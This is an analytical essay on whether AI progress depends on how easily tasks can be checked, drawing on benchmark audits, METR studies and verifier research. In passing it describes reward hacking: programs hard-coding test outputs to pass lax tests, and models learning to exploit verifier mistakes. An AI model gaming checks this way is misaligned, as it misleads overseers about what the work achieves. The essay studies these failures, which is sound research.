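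Answer keys have simpler faults. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found problems with two Tier 4 questions in January 2026, one of which was due to a mistake in its own grading program. Epoch AI released the corrected version in June, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Such errors also complicate Humanity's Last Exam, the most prominent benchmark with known answers that models have yet to solve. It has about 2,500 questions from experts in many fields, and graders compare each answer with a key. In September 2026, the best models were still well short of full marks. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on noze's company blog, Astra came last on the exam in OpenAI's own tables.

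FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. A later review for the exam's makers put disagreement among experts at about 18% for questions in biology, chemistry and health. If the official answers were wrong on 15% of all questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 85%. To score higher, a model would have to give some of the same wrong answers.

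Failure on the exam is therefore weak evidence against the strong version, because an answer key with errors doesn't provide the easy, reliable check that version assumes. But faulty questions don't explain every failure. A fair test would be to remove or correct them and then count how many of the remaining questions the best models still get wrong.

Programming tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real software projects, such as fixing a reported bug, and grades a model's code by running tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, reporting that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. In July, OpenAI also reported faulty tests in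 SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

Training a model with tests like these discourages some correct solutions. Suppose the task is to write a function that rejects negative numbers, and the hidden test checks for a particular error message that the task never mentions. The model makes eight attempts. Five are correct, but only one of those happens to use the right message. DeepSeek's formula gives that attempt a score of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. Training then discourages the four other correct programs exactly as much as the three broken ones.

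Lax tests reward shortcuts, such as a program that hard-codes the expected outputs for a test's three inputs. Shortcuts are often easier to find than real solutions, so they may appear in more attempts, and training will then reinforce them more often.

When a test checks for a requirement that the task doesn't state, a model can pass only by luck or because it has seen the solution before. OpenAI's February audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A score of 100% on a benchmark with such tests would therefore be a reason to suspect that the model had seen solutions before.

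Memorised solutions can make a score misleading even when the check works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws in software. According to noze, Astra scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. It should be easy to test whether an attack works on either version, so the drop suggests that Astra's perfect score came partly from familiarity with published flaws, though the new tasks may also be harder.

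### Which problems become benchmarks?

Wei supports his law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But researchers build benchmarks mainly from tasks they can grade easily, so most solved benchmarks would be easy to check even if checking had no effect on progress. Suppose that 90 of 100 benchmarks are easy to check, and that AI masters 80% of those and 80% of the other 10. It then masters 72 that are easy to check and 8 that are not. Someone who looked only at the successes would see that 90% were easy to check and might credit the checks, although AI succeeded at the same rate in both groups.

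Adamczewski and Bloom describe two earlier benchmarks of open problems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, which include only problems whose solution is an object a program can test, such as a graph or a polynomial. This excludes the vast majority of open problems, which ask for a proof of a general statement. Requiring Lean proofs lets in many more, but only those that can be stated with the definitions available in Lean.

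This undermines the use of benchmarks to show that checks cause progress, as the weak version requires. This matters less for the strong version, to which uncheckable tasks are irrelevant. The problem for the strong version is that benchmarks are an unrepresentative sample of checkable tasks. Their makers usually need to know the answers, so they choose problems that people can already solve. Success on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence about that kind of problem and much weaker evidence about other checkable tasks.

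Companies also choose which results to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that "Successes are announced and failures are not." In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten open problems. The company said each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried at that cost without solving them. If it had tried 100 problems in total at $2,000 each, each solution would have cost $20,000.

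Epoch AI avoids this bias by using a fixed list of 68 conjectures and reporting every failure. Its result of 2 out of 68 is a better guide to what Astra could do in early September than announced breakthroughs are. But within two months, the result was out of date as a guide to what AI in general could do.

### Wei's forecast after 16 months

If "the next few years" means three to five, the deadline for Wei's forecast is between July 2028 and July 2030. Progress on problems that people can already solve is well ahead of that schedule. Models went from almost nothing to nearly full marks in 14 months on FrontierMath Tier 4 and in six months on ARC-AGI-3, though the last third of the ARC-AGI-3 score depended on a special harness.

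The forecast is still undecided for open problems. At the end of October, 51 of the 68 Erdős conjectures were unsolved. These unsolved conjectures don't refute the broader law, because it has no deadline. Some may also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case the law wouldn't apply to them. The 17 solutions don't establish the law either, because solvers tend to get to the easier problems first.

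FrontierMath: Open Problems would make a fairer test of the law over the same period. It had 50 problems, and its makers estimate that 10% to 40% of them have no solution of the required form, so the law implies that AI should be able to solve between 30 and 45. If AI had solved only 20 by July 2030, despite serious attempts, that would count against the law even if only 30 are solvable. The test would need reliable verifiers, however. In July 2026, the makers removed two problems because the programs that checked them were not reliable enough at recognising correct solutions.

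## Does easier checking make progress faster?

Under the weak version, AI should improve faster at tasks that are easier to check, other things equal. A limited search found no study that tests this directly. The closest evidence mostly supports it, but checkable tasks also tend to attract more money, and AI can be much better at one kind of task than another without improving at it any faster.

### What a fair test needs

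A fair test of whether easier checking speeds up progress needs tasks that weren't selected for being easy to grade, which rules out most benchmarks. A catalogue of what people do at work is better because it includes tasks regardless of how hard they are to grade.

Someone has to rate how checkable each task is before seeing how well AI does at it, because a rater who already knows that AI is good at reviewing contracts may decide that contract reviews were easy to check all along. One way to rate checkability is to time experts as they judge answers and record how often two of them agree.

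*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures checkability differently, by comparing how accurately language models judge answers with how accurately they produce them. Models are clearly better at judging than producing answers in Sudoku, competition mathematics and the logic problem 3SAT. The gap is much smaller in factual recall, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. This measure is good for finding tasks on which a model might teach itself, but using it to test the weak version would be partly circular, because the measure depends on how good models already are at the task.

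Comparing progress across tasks also requires a common scale. In percentage points, progress looks slow on tasks with success rates near 100%, because there is little room left to improve. *Log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a success rate p, partly corrects for this. A rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 90% to 96% each increase the log-odds by about 1.

The last requirement is to control for difficulty, training data and spending. Spending can change the result a great deal, but it is probably the hardest of the three to measure because AI companies seldom publish what they spend on each kind of task.

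### Checkability or money?

Suppose that AI gains about 30 percentage points a year on checkable tasks and 10 on others. Splitting the tasks by funding gives these invented figures:

| | Yearly gain if well funded | Yearly gain if poorly funded | Share well funded | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 35 | 12 | 80% | 30.4 |
| Hard to check | 25 | 8 | 10% | 9.7 |

The raw gap between easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks is 20.7 points, but easy checking adds only 10 points among well-funded tasks and only 4 among poorly funded ones. If 45% of both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks were well funded, their averages would be 22.4 and 15.7, a gap of 6.7 points. About two thirds of the raw gap therefore comes from differences in funding.

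A defender of the weak version can reply that checkability may cause some of the funding. If a company spends more on a task because it can train a model against an automatic check, the check speeds up progress partly through that spending, and controlling for funding leaves out that part of the effect. If checkability caused the whole difference in funding, its full effect would be 20.7 points.

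Companies also fund tasks for other reasons, such as the revenue that Karpathy emphasises. A company might invest heavily in programming because customers pay for it, whether or not tests exist. Suppose that adding a good check to a hard-to-check kind of task would raise its chance of being well funded from 10% to 45%. Its expected gain would then rise from 9.7 to 22.4 points a year, an increase of about 13 points.

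That figure of 13 is the one to use for forecasting what will happen after a new check appears, and the 6.7 is for judging whether a check helps a model learn on a fixed budget. Observers of real AI progress usually see only the raw gap.

### Rates in different domains

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared rates of progress across several domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A system's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human professional. METR estimated horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. For those that published only an overall score, it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks. METR warns that the individual results are noisy.

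In software, mathematics contests and science questions, time horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use would stay just under two years behind the other domains for as long as the rates matched. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks newer systems, also reports similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons.

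This provides little evidence for or against the weak version, because nearly all the benchmarks were easy to score. METR points out that benchmarks that are easy to score are also easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, and that people may create benchmarks in areas where they expect quick progress. Without a group of tasks that are hard to check, there is nothing to compare the fast rates with.

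The one exception was Tesla's self-driving system, whose horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with three months for a mock mathematics contest. Driving fits the weak version, since finding out whether a car has become safer takes many miles on real roads. But because driving also differs from mathematics in its hardware, its data and the number of companies working on the system, and because METR used a different method to estimate its horizon, the comparison can't isolate the effect of checking.

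### Work that people judge

A large survey of workers provides better evidence about tasks without automatic scores. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) selected tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation involves. They kept tasks with a substantial text component on which, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model could save at least 10% of the time. 41 models attempted 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, and people with experience of the work made more than 60,000 judgements.

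The judges rated each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would, with 7 or more meaning that it was usable without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of five minutes to 24 hours, it rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. According to Mertens and colleagues, the closest earlier work is OpenAI's GDPval, which compared AI output with professionals' work in 44 occupations and also relies on expert judgement.

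So AI is improving steadily at work that has no answer key. Whether it improves more slowly than on checkable work depends on how progress is measured. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task AI completes at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than in METR's software trend. But success in their data barely depends on task length, so a slight improvement greatly increases the length of task that AI appears able to complete. They warn about this and prefer to track success rates.

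Log-odds allow a rough comparison. If *b* is the drop in log-odds when a task becomes ten times longer, then

yearly rise in log-odds = 12 × log₁₀(2) × *b* / doubling time in months

For the worker-judged tasks, *b* is 0.27 and the doubling time is 2.7 months, which gives a rise of 0.36 a year. Mertens and colleagues put *b* at 1.08 for METR's software and research tasks. METR's doubling time has been about four months since 2024, which gives a rise of 0.98 a year, 2.7 times the rate for the worker-judged tasks.

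This is a raw gap, like the 20.7 points in the invented example. Software has attracted a lot of money and training, and the two studies used different models and procedures. Errors in human judgement also make progress look slower than it is. Suppose judges reject 20% of correct answers and accept 20% of incorrect ones. If the true success rate rises from 50% to 90%, they will report a rise from 50% to 74%, which hides about half of the improvement in log-odds. Such errors are more likely where answers are hard to check.

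Comparing types of job within the survey avoids some of these problems, because every task went through the same kind of judging. Newer models improved by broadly similar amounts across types of job, with only a few exceptions. "Computer and mathematical" work had a success rate of 55.6%, below the overall average of 60%, while "community and social service" work had 61.5%. If checkability made a large difference, we might expect computer work to stand out.

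This counts somewhat against a strong effect, but Mertens and colleagues didn't measure how checkable the tasks were, and job types are a crude substitute. Computer work includes documents that no test can grade. The survey also covered only self-contained answers of at most 700 words, so models could not run a program and fix its errors, which is where automatic checks help most.

### Tests and reviewers on the same code

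Judging the same work by two standards removes many of the differences between tasks, because the model, its training and the problem are identical. METR has done this twice with computer code, comparing automatic tests with human review.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

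Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one had faulty core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. This shows a large difference in level between performance on the tests and on the softer goals, but only for one model at one time. METR noted that the model had made partial progress on the softer goals, and that progress on them could be just as fast but lag behind.

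METR (2026) followed this with a study that could estimate a rate. Four developers who maintain three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for 95 problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a score of 100% means that reviewers approved a model's patches as often as the human-written ones.

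On average, the approval scores were 24.2 points below the test scores (standard error 2.7) and rose 9.6 points a year more slowly (standard error 5.5). The difference in level is well established, but the difference in speed could be due to chance. The difference in speed shrinks to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when only models that were the best available at release are counted. Approval scores rose more slowly than test scores for two of the projects and faster for the third, scikit-learn, though the scikit-learn estimate is noisy. METR calls this weak evidence that approval improves more slowly.

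Even a reliable difference would need careful interpretation, because METR assumed that reviewers would reject any patch that failed the tests. Overall approval is therefore the share of patches that pass the tests multiplied by the share of those that reviewers accept. If the first share rises from 40% to 80% and the second from 50% to 65%, overall approval rises from 20% to 52%. That is 8 points less than the rise in the test score, even though the qualities that only reviewers can judge have also improved. METR saw this kind of improvement in its data, where the step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly a gain in code quality.

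METR's reviewers looked at a sample of patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. But the assumption could still be wrong. If METR's sample contained many of the faulty tests that OpenAI's audit found in this benchmark, the true approval rates are higher than reported.

### Engineering and research

Programming and research often happen in the same project, but checking whether code runs is much easier than checking whether an idea was worth pursuing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this contrast in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper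 as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, collaborators on the project had been roughly right about the research, giving a median 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". They had been too pessimistic about the engineering, with 9 of 11 expecting the agents to get stuck on an error they couldn't resolve.

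The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but discarded them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the work. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

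This fits the weak version, but the research was probably harder to do than the engineering, as well as harder to check. The original authors had spent months on the questions, and they knew that an AI had written the papers they were marking. The experiment also covers only one point in time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it on more papers with newer models, which would show whether the research is catching up with the engineering.

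Some of the failures don't fit the weak version. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, although the conference rejects papers longer than nine pages without review. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, although they could see their spending and had instructions to use what remained. Page counts and running totals are among the easiest things to check, so an easy check isn't enough if training never rewarded a model for acting on it.

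Kirgis and colleagues also considered whether the AI reviews could serve as a training signal. A reliable judge of research could speed up progress considerably. The agents' own reviewer judged about fifteen rounds of drafts and never accepted one, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later raised. But all the drafts were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. Testing whether the reviewer can tell good papers from poor ones would require giving it good papers too.

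### A head start or a faster rate?

A theoretical model of how people work with AI gives one account of how checks might make a large difference to levels without changing the rate. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a series of E decisions. The AI can guess what the person wants for most of them, but a fraction ν ("nu") are novel, and the person has to specify those. The person also spends time checking the work, correcting it and dividing it into parts. If each costs a fixed amount per decision, total human effort H is

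H = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

A task twice as large then takes twice as much human effort. A better AI lowers the number in brackets, but H stays proportional to E.

Verifiability, v, runs from 0 to 1 and also works on the number in brackets, because an AI with an automatic check can find and fix some of its own mistakes. In one of Liang's worked cases, the effort per decision is

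H/E = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

When ν is 0.3, each decision takes 0.37 units of effort in a task with no automatic check and 0.08 in a task with a perfect one. The perfect check saves 78% of the effort whether the task has 1,000 decisions (80 units instead of 370) or 2,000 (160 instead of 740).

Suppose a better AI halves ν to 0.15. Effort falls by 41% without a check, from 0.37 to 0.22, and by 38% with one, from 0.08 to 0.05. The checkable task still takes far less effort, but it improves no faster. This result depends on ν falling equally in both cases, which a defender of the weak version would dispute. If AI models train mostly on tasks with checks, more of the decisions in those tasks should become familiar, and ν should fall faster there. The model used here has no equation for training, so it can't show whether this happens.

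Its main result also comes largely from its assumptions, as Liang acknowledges. In simulations of the model, human effort grew in almost exact proportion to task size, but the effort each decision takes was built in, and the simulations used no data from real projects. The paper also isn't entirely consistent about verification. Liang writes that a check does not reduce ν, because knowing whether an answer is right doesn't reveal the right answer, but in the formula a perfect check removes 80% of the effort of novel decisions.

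Liang also says the model would fail if an AI learned enough during the task to need less and less instruction. If the novel share fell in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of decisions made so far, the effort of specifying the task would grow only with the logarithm of its size. Doubling a long task would then add only a small, fixed amount of instruction.

### Checks that people build

People can change how easy a task is to check, although this is treated as fixed in a fair test. For example, when an agent uses a computer to shop or make bookings, judging whether it succeeded can mean examining dozens of screenshots for a wrong date or an extra item in the basket.

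In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built the Universal Verifier, a program that checks the work of computer use agents. It uses a language model to write criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, and looks separately for unrequested side effects. Then it decides whether the user's goal was met.

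They compared it with the original versions of two older verifiers on two sets of human-labelled attempts, one of 140 and one of 106. Each cell gives the figure for the larger set first.

| Verifier | Failed attempts it accepted | Successful attempts it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebJudge | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

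The Universal Verifier rarely rewards a failure, but it misses nearly a third of real successes. For training, rewarding failures can matter more than missing successes when successes are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds at 100. With the error rates from the first set, the Universal Verifier accepts 68 successes and 9 failures, so 88% of its rewards are correct. WebVoyager's judge accepts 76 successes and 405 failures, so only 16% of its rewards are correct. With the rates from the second set, the Universal Verifier accepts 69 successes and 72 failures, so about half of its rewards are wrong even though it accepts only 8% of failures.

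The human labels are uncertain. The Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. When Rosset and colleagues showed the verifier's reasoning to the people who labelled the second set, the labellers changed about 17% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some of the verifier's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by people. The experiments measured agreement with human labels, which does not show that an agent trained with the verifier would improve faster.

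Building it took one expert about three weeks and 32 rounds of experiments. An AI agent that started from a list of design principles, with the prompts left blank, reached about 70% of the quality of the expert's version in roughly a day. The agent tended to make small, cautious changes and missed the major design decisions. But when it started from the expert's best version, it found further improvements.

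In law, it may be possible to make only part of a task checkable. *Closing the Loop* proposes translating statutes into a formal language so that a program can verify deadlines, tax calculations and eligibility rules, and its verdicts can serve as rewards in training. Formalising French family-benefit rules has already exposed a bug in the official software. For questions such as whether a punishment is proportionate, the program could confirm only that an argument covers every required step and that its inferences are valid, and lawyers could still disagree about the premises.

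In an earlier experiment that the article cites, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into such a language, and 88.8% of the resulting code had valid syntax. Valid code can still misstate the law, so people would have to check some of the translations before anyone trained a model on them.

### When the predictor moves

If people keep building checks, a study testing the weak version has to record how checkable each task was at the start of each period and compare that with later progress. Suppose that AI gains 20 points a year on ten tasks and 5 on ten others, for reasons unrelated to checking, and that developers then build verifiers for the first ten because those look promising. A researcher who classifies the tasks at the end will find that checkable tasks improved four times as fast, even though none of them had a check at the start.

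Better AI can also produce better checks. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge, the judge accepted 10% of the failures in the first set, down from 45%, although it also rejected more successes. Causation therefore runs in both directions, and a correlation between progress and checkability can't show how strong each effect is.

Today's checks may still be a useful guide for a short forecast. Over ten years, a forecaster also has to predict which checks people will build. If Karpathy is right that almost everything can become verifiable to some extent, the more useful measure is how much work it would take to build a good check. Three weeks of expert work is very little for a task as valuable as operating a computer. A reliable judge of research ideas might take far longer, and nobody knows whether the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues'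 experiment are close to being one.

New verifiers also make a much better test possible. Researchers could pick 40 kinds of work that lack automatic verifiers, choose 20 at random, and build and publish verifiers for those. At three weeks each, that would take 60 weeks of expert time. Random choice would make the two groups similar in difficulty, data and funding at the start, apart from chance differences. Any funding that the verifiers later attracted would count as part of their effect. Human experts who didn't know which kinds of work had verifiers would have to grade progress in both groups, because models trained against a verifier may learn to exploit its mistakes.

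## Why might superhuman performance require a check?

A model that learns by imitation improves by making its output more like what people wrote, so it has no obvious reason to become better than those people. The argument that it needs a check to surpass them has four steps:

1. Imitation aims at human work.
2. To do better than the best people, a system must sometimes prefer an answer that they would not have given.
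3. That preference has to track quality, because most departures from expert practice make things worse.
4. Whatever supplies such a preference is a check.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to change a surgeon's standard method for an operation, and 10 of them would help patients. A system that copies the surgeon never tries any of the changes, and one that picks a change at random gets no benefit 99% of the time. To beat the surgeon, a system needs something that makes it more likely to choose one of the 10, such as patients' results, a simulation or another expert's opinion.

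The first step is weaker than it looks because a model imitates many people at once, but the argument depends mostly on the fourth. If a "check" is anything that makes better answers more likely, the fourth step is true by definition, and the conclusion means little more than that good performance has a cause. If a check has to judge proposed answers, the step is no longer true by definition. It is false if a system can come to favour good answers without anything having judged them, which might happen in several ways.

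### Pooling

Five experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, and with 25 such experts it would be right about 98%. The person counting the votes doesn't need to know anything about the subject. A defender of the necessity claim could call the count a check, since it accepts one answer and rejects another. But the count measures only agreement, which indicates quality only if the experts make different mistakes.

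In each row below, every expert is still right 70% of the time:

| How the five experts err | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently | 83.7% |
| All wrong together on 20% of questions, independently on the rest | 78.7% |
| Always on the same questions | 70% |

In the second row, even a million experts could not raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. Voting can also reduce accuracy. On questions where a misconception is common and each expert has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five experts is right 32% of the time.

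A language model can pool the answers in its training texts without an explicit vote. If 70% of the texts that address a question contain answer A and 30% contain B, the model learns roughly those proportions. How often it then gives each answer depends on its *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly it favours the most likely words. At a temperature of 1, it answers A 70% of the time. At 0.5, the odds are squared from 7:3 to 49:9, so it answers A about 84% of the time. Near zero, it almost always answers A, which matches the result of a majority vote.

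Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They used about a billion games from the website Lichess to train three small models to predict the text of game records. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300 and the third on games by players rated up to 1500. They gave the models neither a board nor a list of the rules. The records included each game's result, but training did not reward the models for copying winners' moves.

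Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500, well above those of every player they had learned from. They did not do this at a temperature of 1, where, according to a proof in the paper, a model that has learned the experts' average behaviour can't beat the best of them. (The proof assumes that all the experts contribute equally on every kind of position.)

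The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players often choose reasonable moves but make different blunders, because averaging over many players then removes the blunders.

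The third model did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, the stronger players' moves were indeed less varied. If this pattern continues, pooling helps less the stronger the players are, which would make superhuman play harder to reach this way. But three models are weak evidence for a trend, and 1500 is only the rating that Lichess gives new players.

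The experiment still shows that a system can surpass everyone it imitates without having its attempts scored. The same mechanism could produce superhuman performance on a task where the best experts make independent mistakes. If five top radiologists were each right 90% of the time, their majority would be right 99% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

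### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this kind of pooling "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model might surpass its sources. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on texts about fictional people and places by simulated experts. In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, yet the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts agreed on each true answer, while the false beliefs of the other 80 were spread over many answers. The researchers designed the simulation to make those errors independent, and they acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

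The second way, skill selection, works even when misconceptions are common, as long as people write mostly about what they know. Suppose that a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, so each averages 70% across the two fields. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the text about law and the doctor 90% of the text about medicine, a model that simply reproduced the mix would be right 86% of the time in both fields:

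0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

An AI system could beat two experts from different fields overall without beating either in their own field. It would be a better generalist than they are, but superhuman only if the task covers both fields.

In the third, skill generalisation, the model gives an answer that none of its sources knew. A pharmacologist might know that a certain enzyme breaks down a drug, and a food chemist that a certain fruit blocks the enzyme. Neither can say that eating the fruit is risky for someone on the drug, but a model that learned both facts could work it out. To do this, the model has to store the facts in a form it can combine, instead of memorising each answer separately.

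This is the most direct challenge to the fourth step, since nothing judged the answer about the fruit and the drug before the model gave it. But a model that combines facts freely will also reach false conclusions. For example, the fruit might block the enzyme only in a test tube. A model that is reliable as well as original has to make good inferences, so we need to ask where it learned to make them.

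### Skills from checkable tasks

One answer is that it learned them on tasks with checks. Suppose that a report on a failing bridge requires ten inferences and one judgement about which cause to investigate first, and that the report is useful only if all eleven are right. These figures are invented:

| | Each inference | Judgement | Whole report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human engineer | 97% | 85% | 63% |
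| Model before training on mathematics and code | 95% | 75% | 45% |
| Model after that training | 99% | 75% | 68% |

The model outperforms the engineer even though no bridge report was ever scored and its judgement is still worse than hers. This would refute narrow necessity, which requires a check on the same kind of task. Broad necessity would still hold only if mathematics counts as closely related to bridge engineering.

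It is uncertain how far such transfer goes in practice. Yin and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved a small model's conversation, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has seen substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to other tasks. Neither compared a model with the best human experts on the unchecked tasks. The example also depends on how the work is split between inference and judgement. If the report needed one inference and ten judgements, better inference would hardly help.

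### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers studying *weak-to-strong generalisation* test whether a student can surpass a teacher that is often wrong. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a weak model teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for people training a system more capable than themselves. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), early studies showed that students can outperform their weak teachers, but they still do worse than students trained on correct labels.

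*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual explanation, which is that the strong model has already learned most of what it needs from pre-training, so the teacher only has to bring that knowledge out. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 translations as good or bad and gets 200 wrong. If the errors follow no pattern, the simplest rule that fits most of the labels may be the true distinction between good and bad translations, and the strong model can learn it despite the errors. But if the teacher approves every long translation, the strong model can easily learn that habit too.

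Later papers describe the same weakness. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats a warning from the original work that a strong model may imitate its teacher's errors when those errors are easy to learn. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, within its own statistical framework, that training on biased labels generally doesn't lead to the right answer, however much data there is. More data, like pooling, averages out random errors but not systematic ones.

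*Trust Functions* treats the problem as identifying which of the teacher's labels are correct. That is still verification, although the student might be able to do some of it. The paper cites evidence that a model's internal state can reflect whether an answer is correct even when its final output is wrong. Asking the weaker model to judge answers instead of supplying them may not help much. Song and colleagues found that a given judge became less useful as the model it judged grew more capable, because the remaining errors were harder to spot.

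Weak-to-strong results count against the simple idea that a student can't outperform its teacher. But they don't show superhuman performance, because the teachers were models weaker than the student, and much of the student's existing knowledge came from people.

### How much does learning without a verifier cost?

Some of the evidence for the necessity version comes from comparing imitation with training that uses a verifier. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) considers two ways to improve a model. The model can imitate *n* correct worked solutions, or make *n* attempts of its own and learn which were right.

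In this theory, the model may write up to H tokens (word fragments) on each problem. It earns nothing until it reaches the right answer, and then one point for every token left. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a model that finds the answer after 400 tokens earns about 600 points, and one that finds it after 900 earns about 100.

They prove that, in the worst case, an imitator falls short of the best available expert by at least the order of H/√n points. A simple method with a verifier falls short by at most the order of H/n. Leaving out constant factors, the shortfalls look like this:

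| H and n | Imitation | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

When the amount of training data grows in step with H, the gap between the two methods grows at least as fast as √H.

The result assumes that, before this training, the model's solutions to a given problem vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer, and that the model has a reasonable chance of producing one that is clearly better than its average. An imitator then has to copy both direct and roundabout solutions, with no indication of which are better. A reward for finding the answer sooner provides that information.

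The growing gap is less damaging to imitation than it sounds, because the imitator's shortfall in the table falls from 10% to 1% of the maximum score. Setlur and colleagues argue that wasted tokens explain only part of the gap, because with large budgets a model can keep up with the best expert only by solving problems it couldn't solve before. The "expert" in the theory has to stay fairly close to the original model, so it doesn't represent the best human mathematician.

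The main experiment tested small Llama models on MATH, a set of competition problems. One version imitated records in which several wrong solutions led up to a right one. The other wrote several separate solutions, and a trained verifier chose among them. With the same training data, the version with the verifier used computation about eight times as efficiently when answering. In a separate comparison with a fixed amount of computation for answering, it used training data about six times as efficiently. But imitation did better on problems whose solutions varied little, partly because the verifier made mistakes.

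This supports the weak version more directly than the necessity version, because it shows that learning is less efficient without a verifier, but not that it eventually stops improving. The imitator also had some help from checking, since the experimenters needed an answer key to select its examples, all of which ended in correct answers.

### Can a model be its own check?

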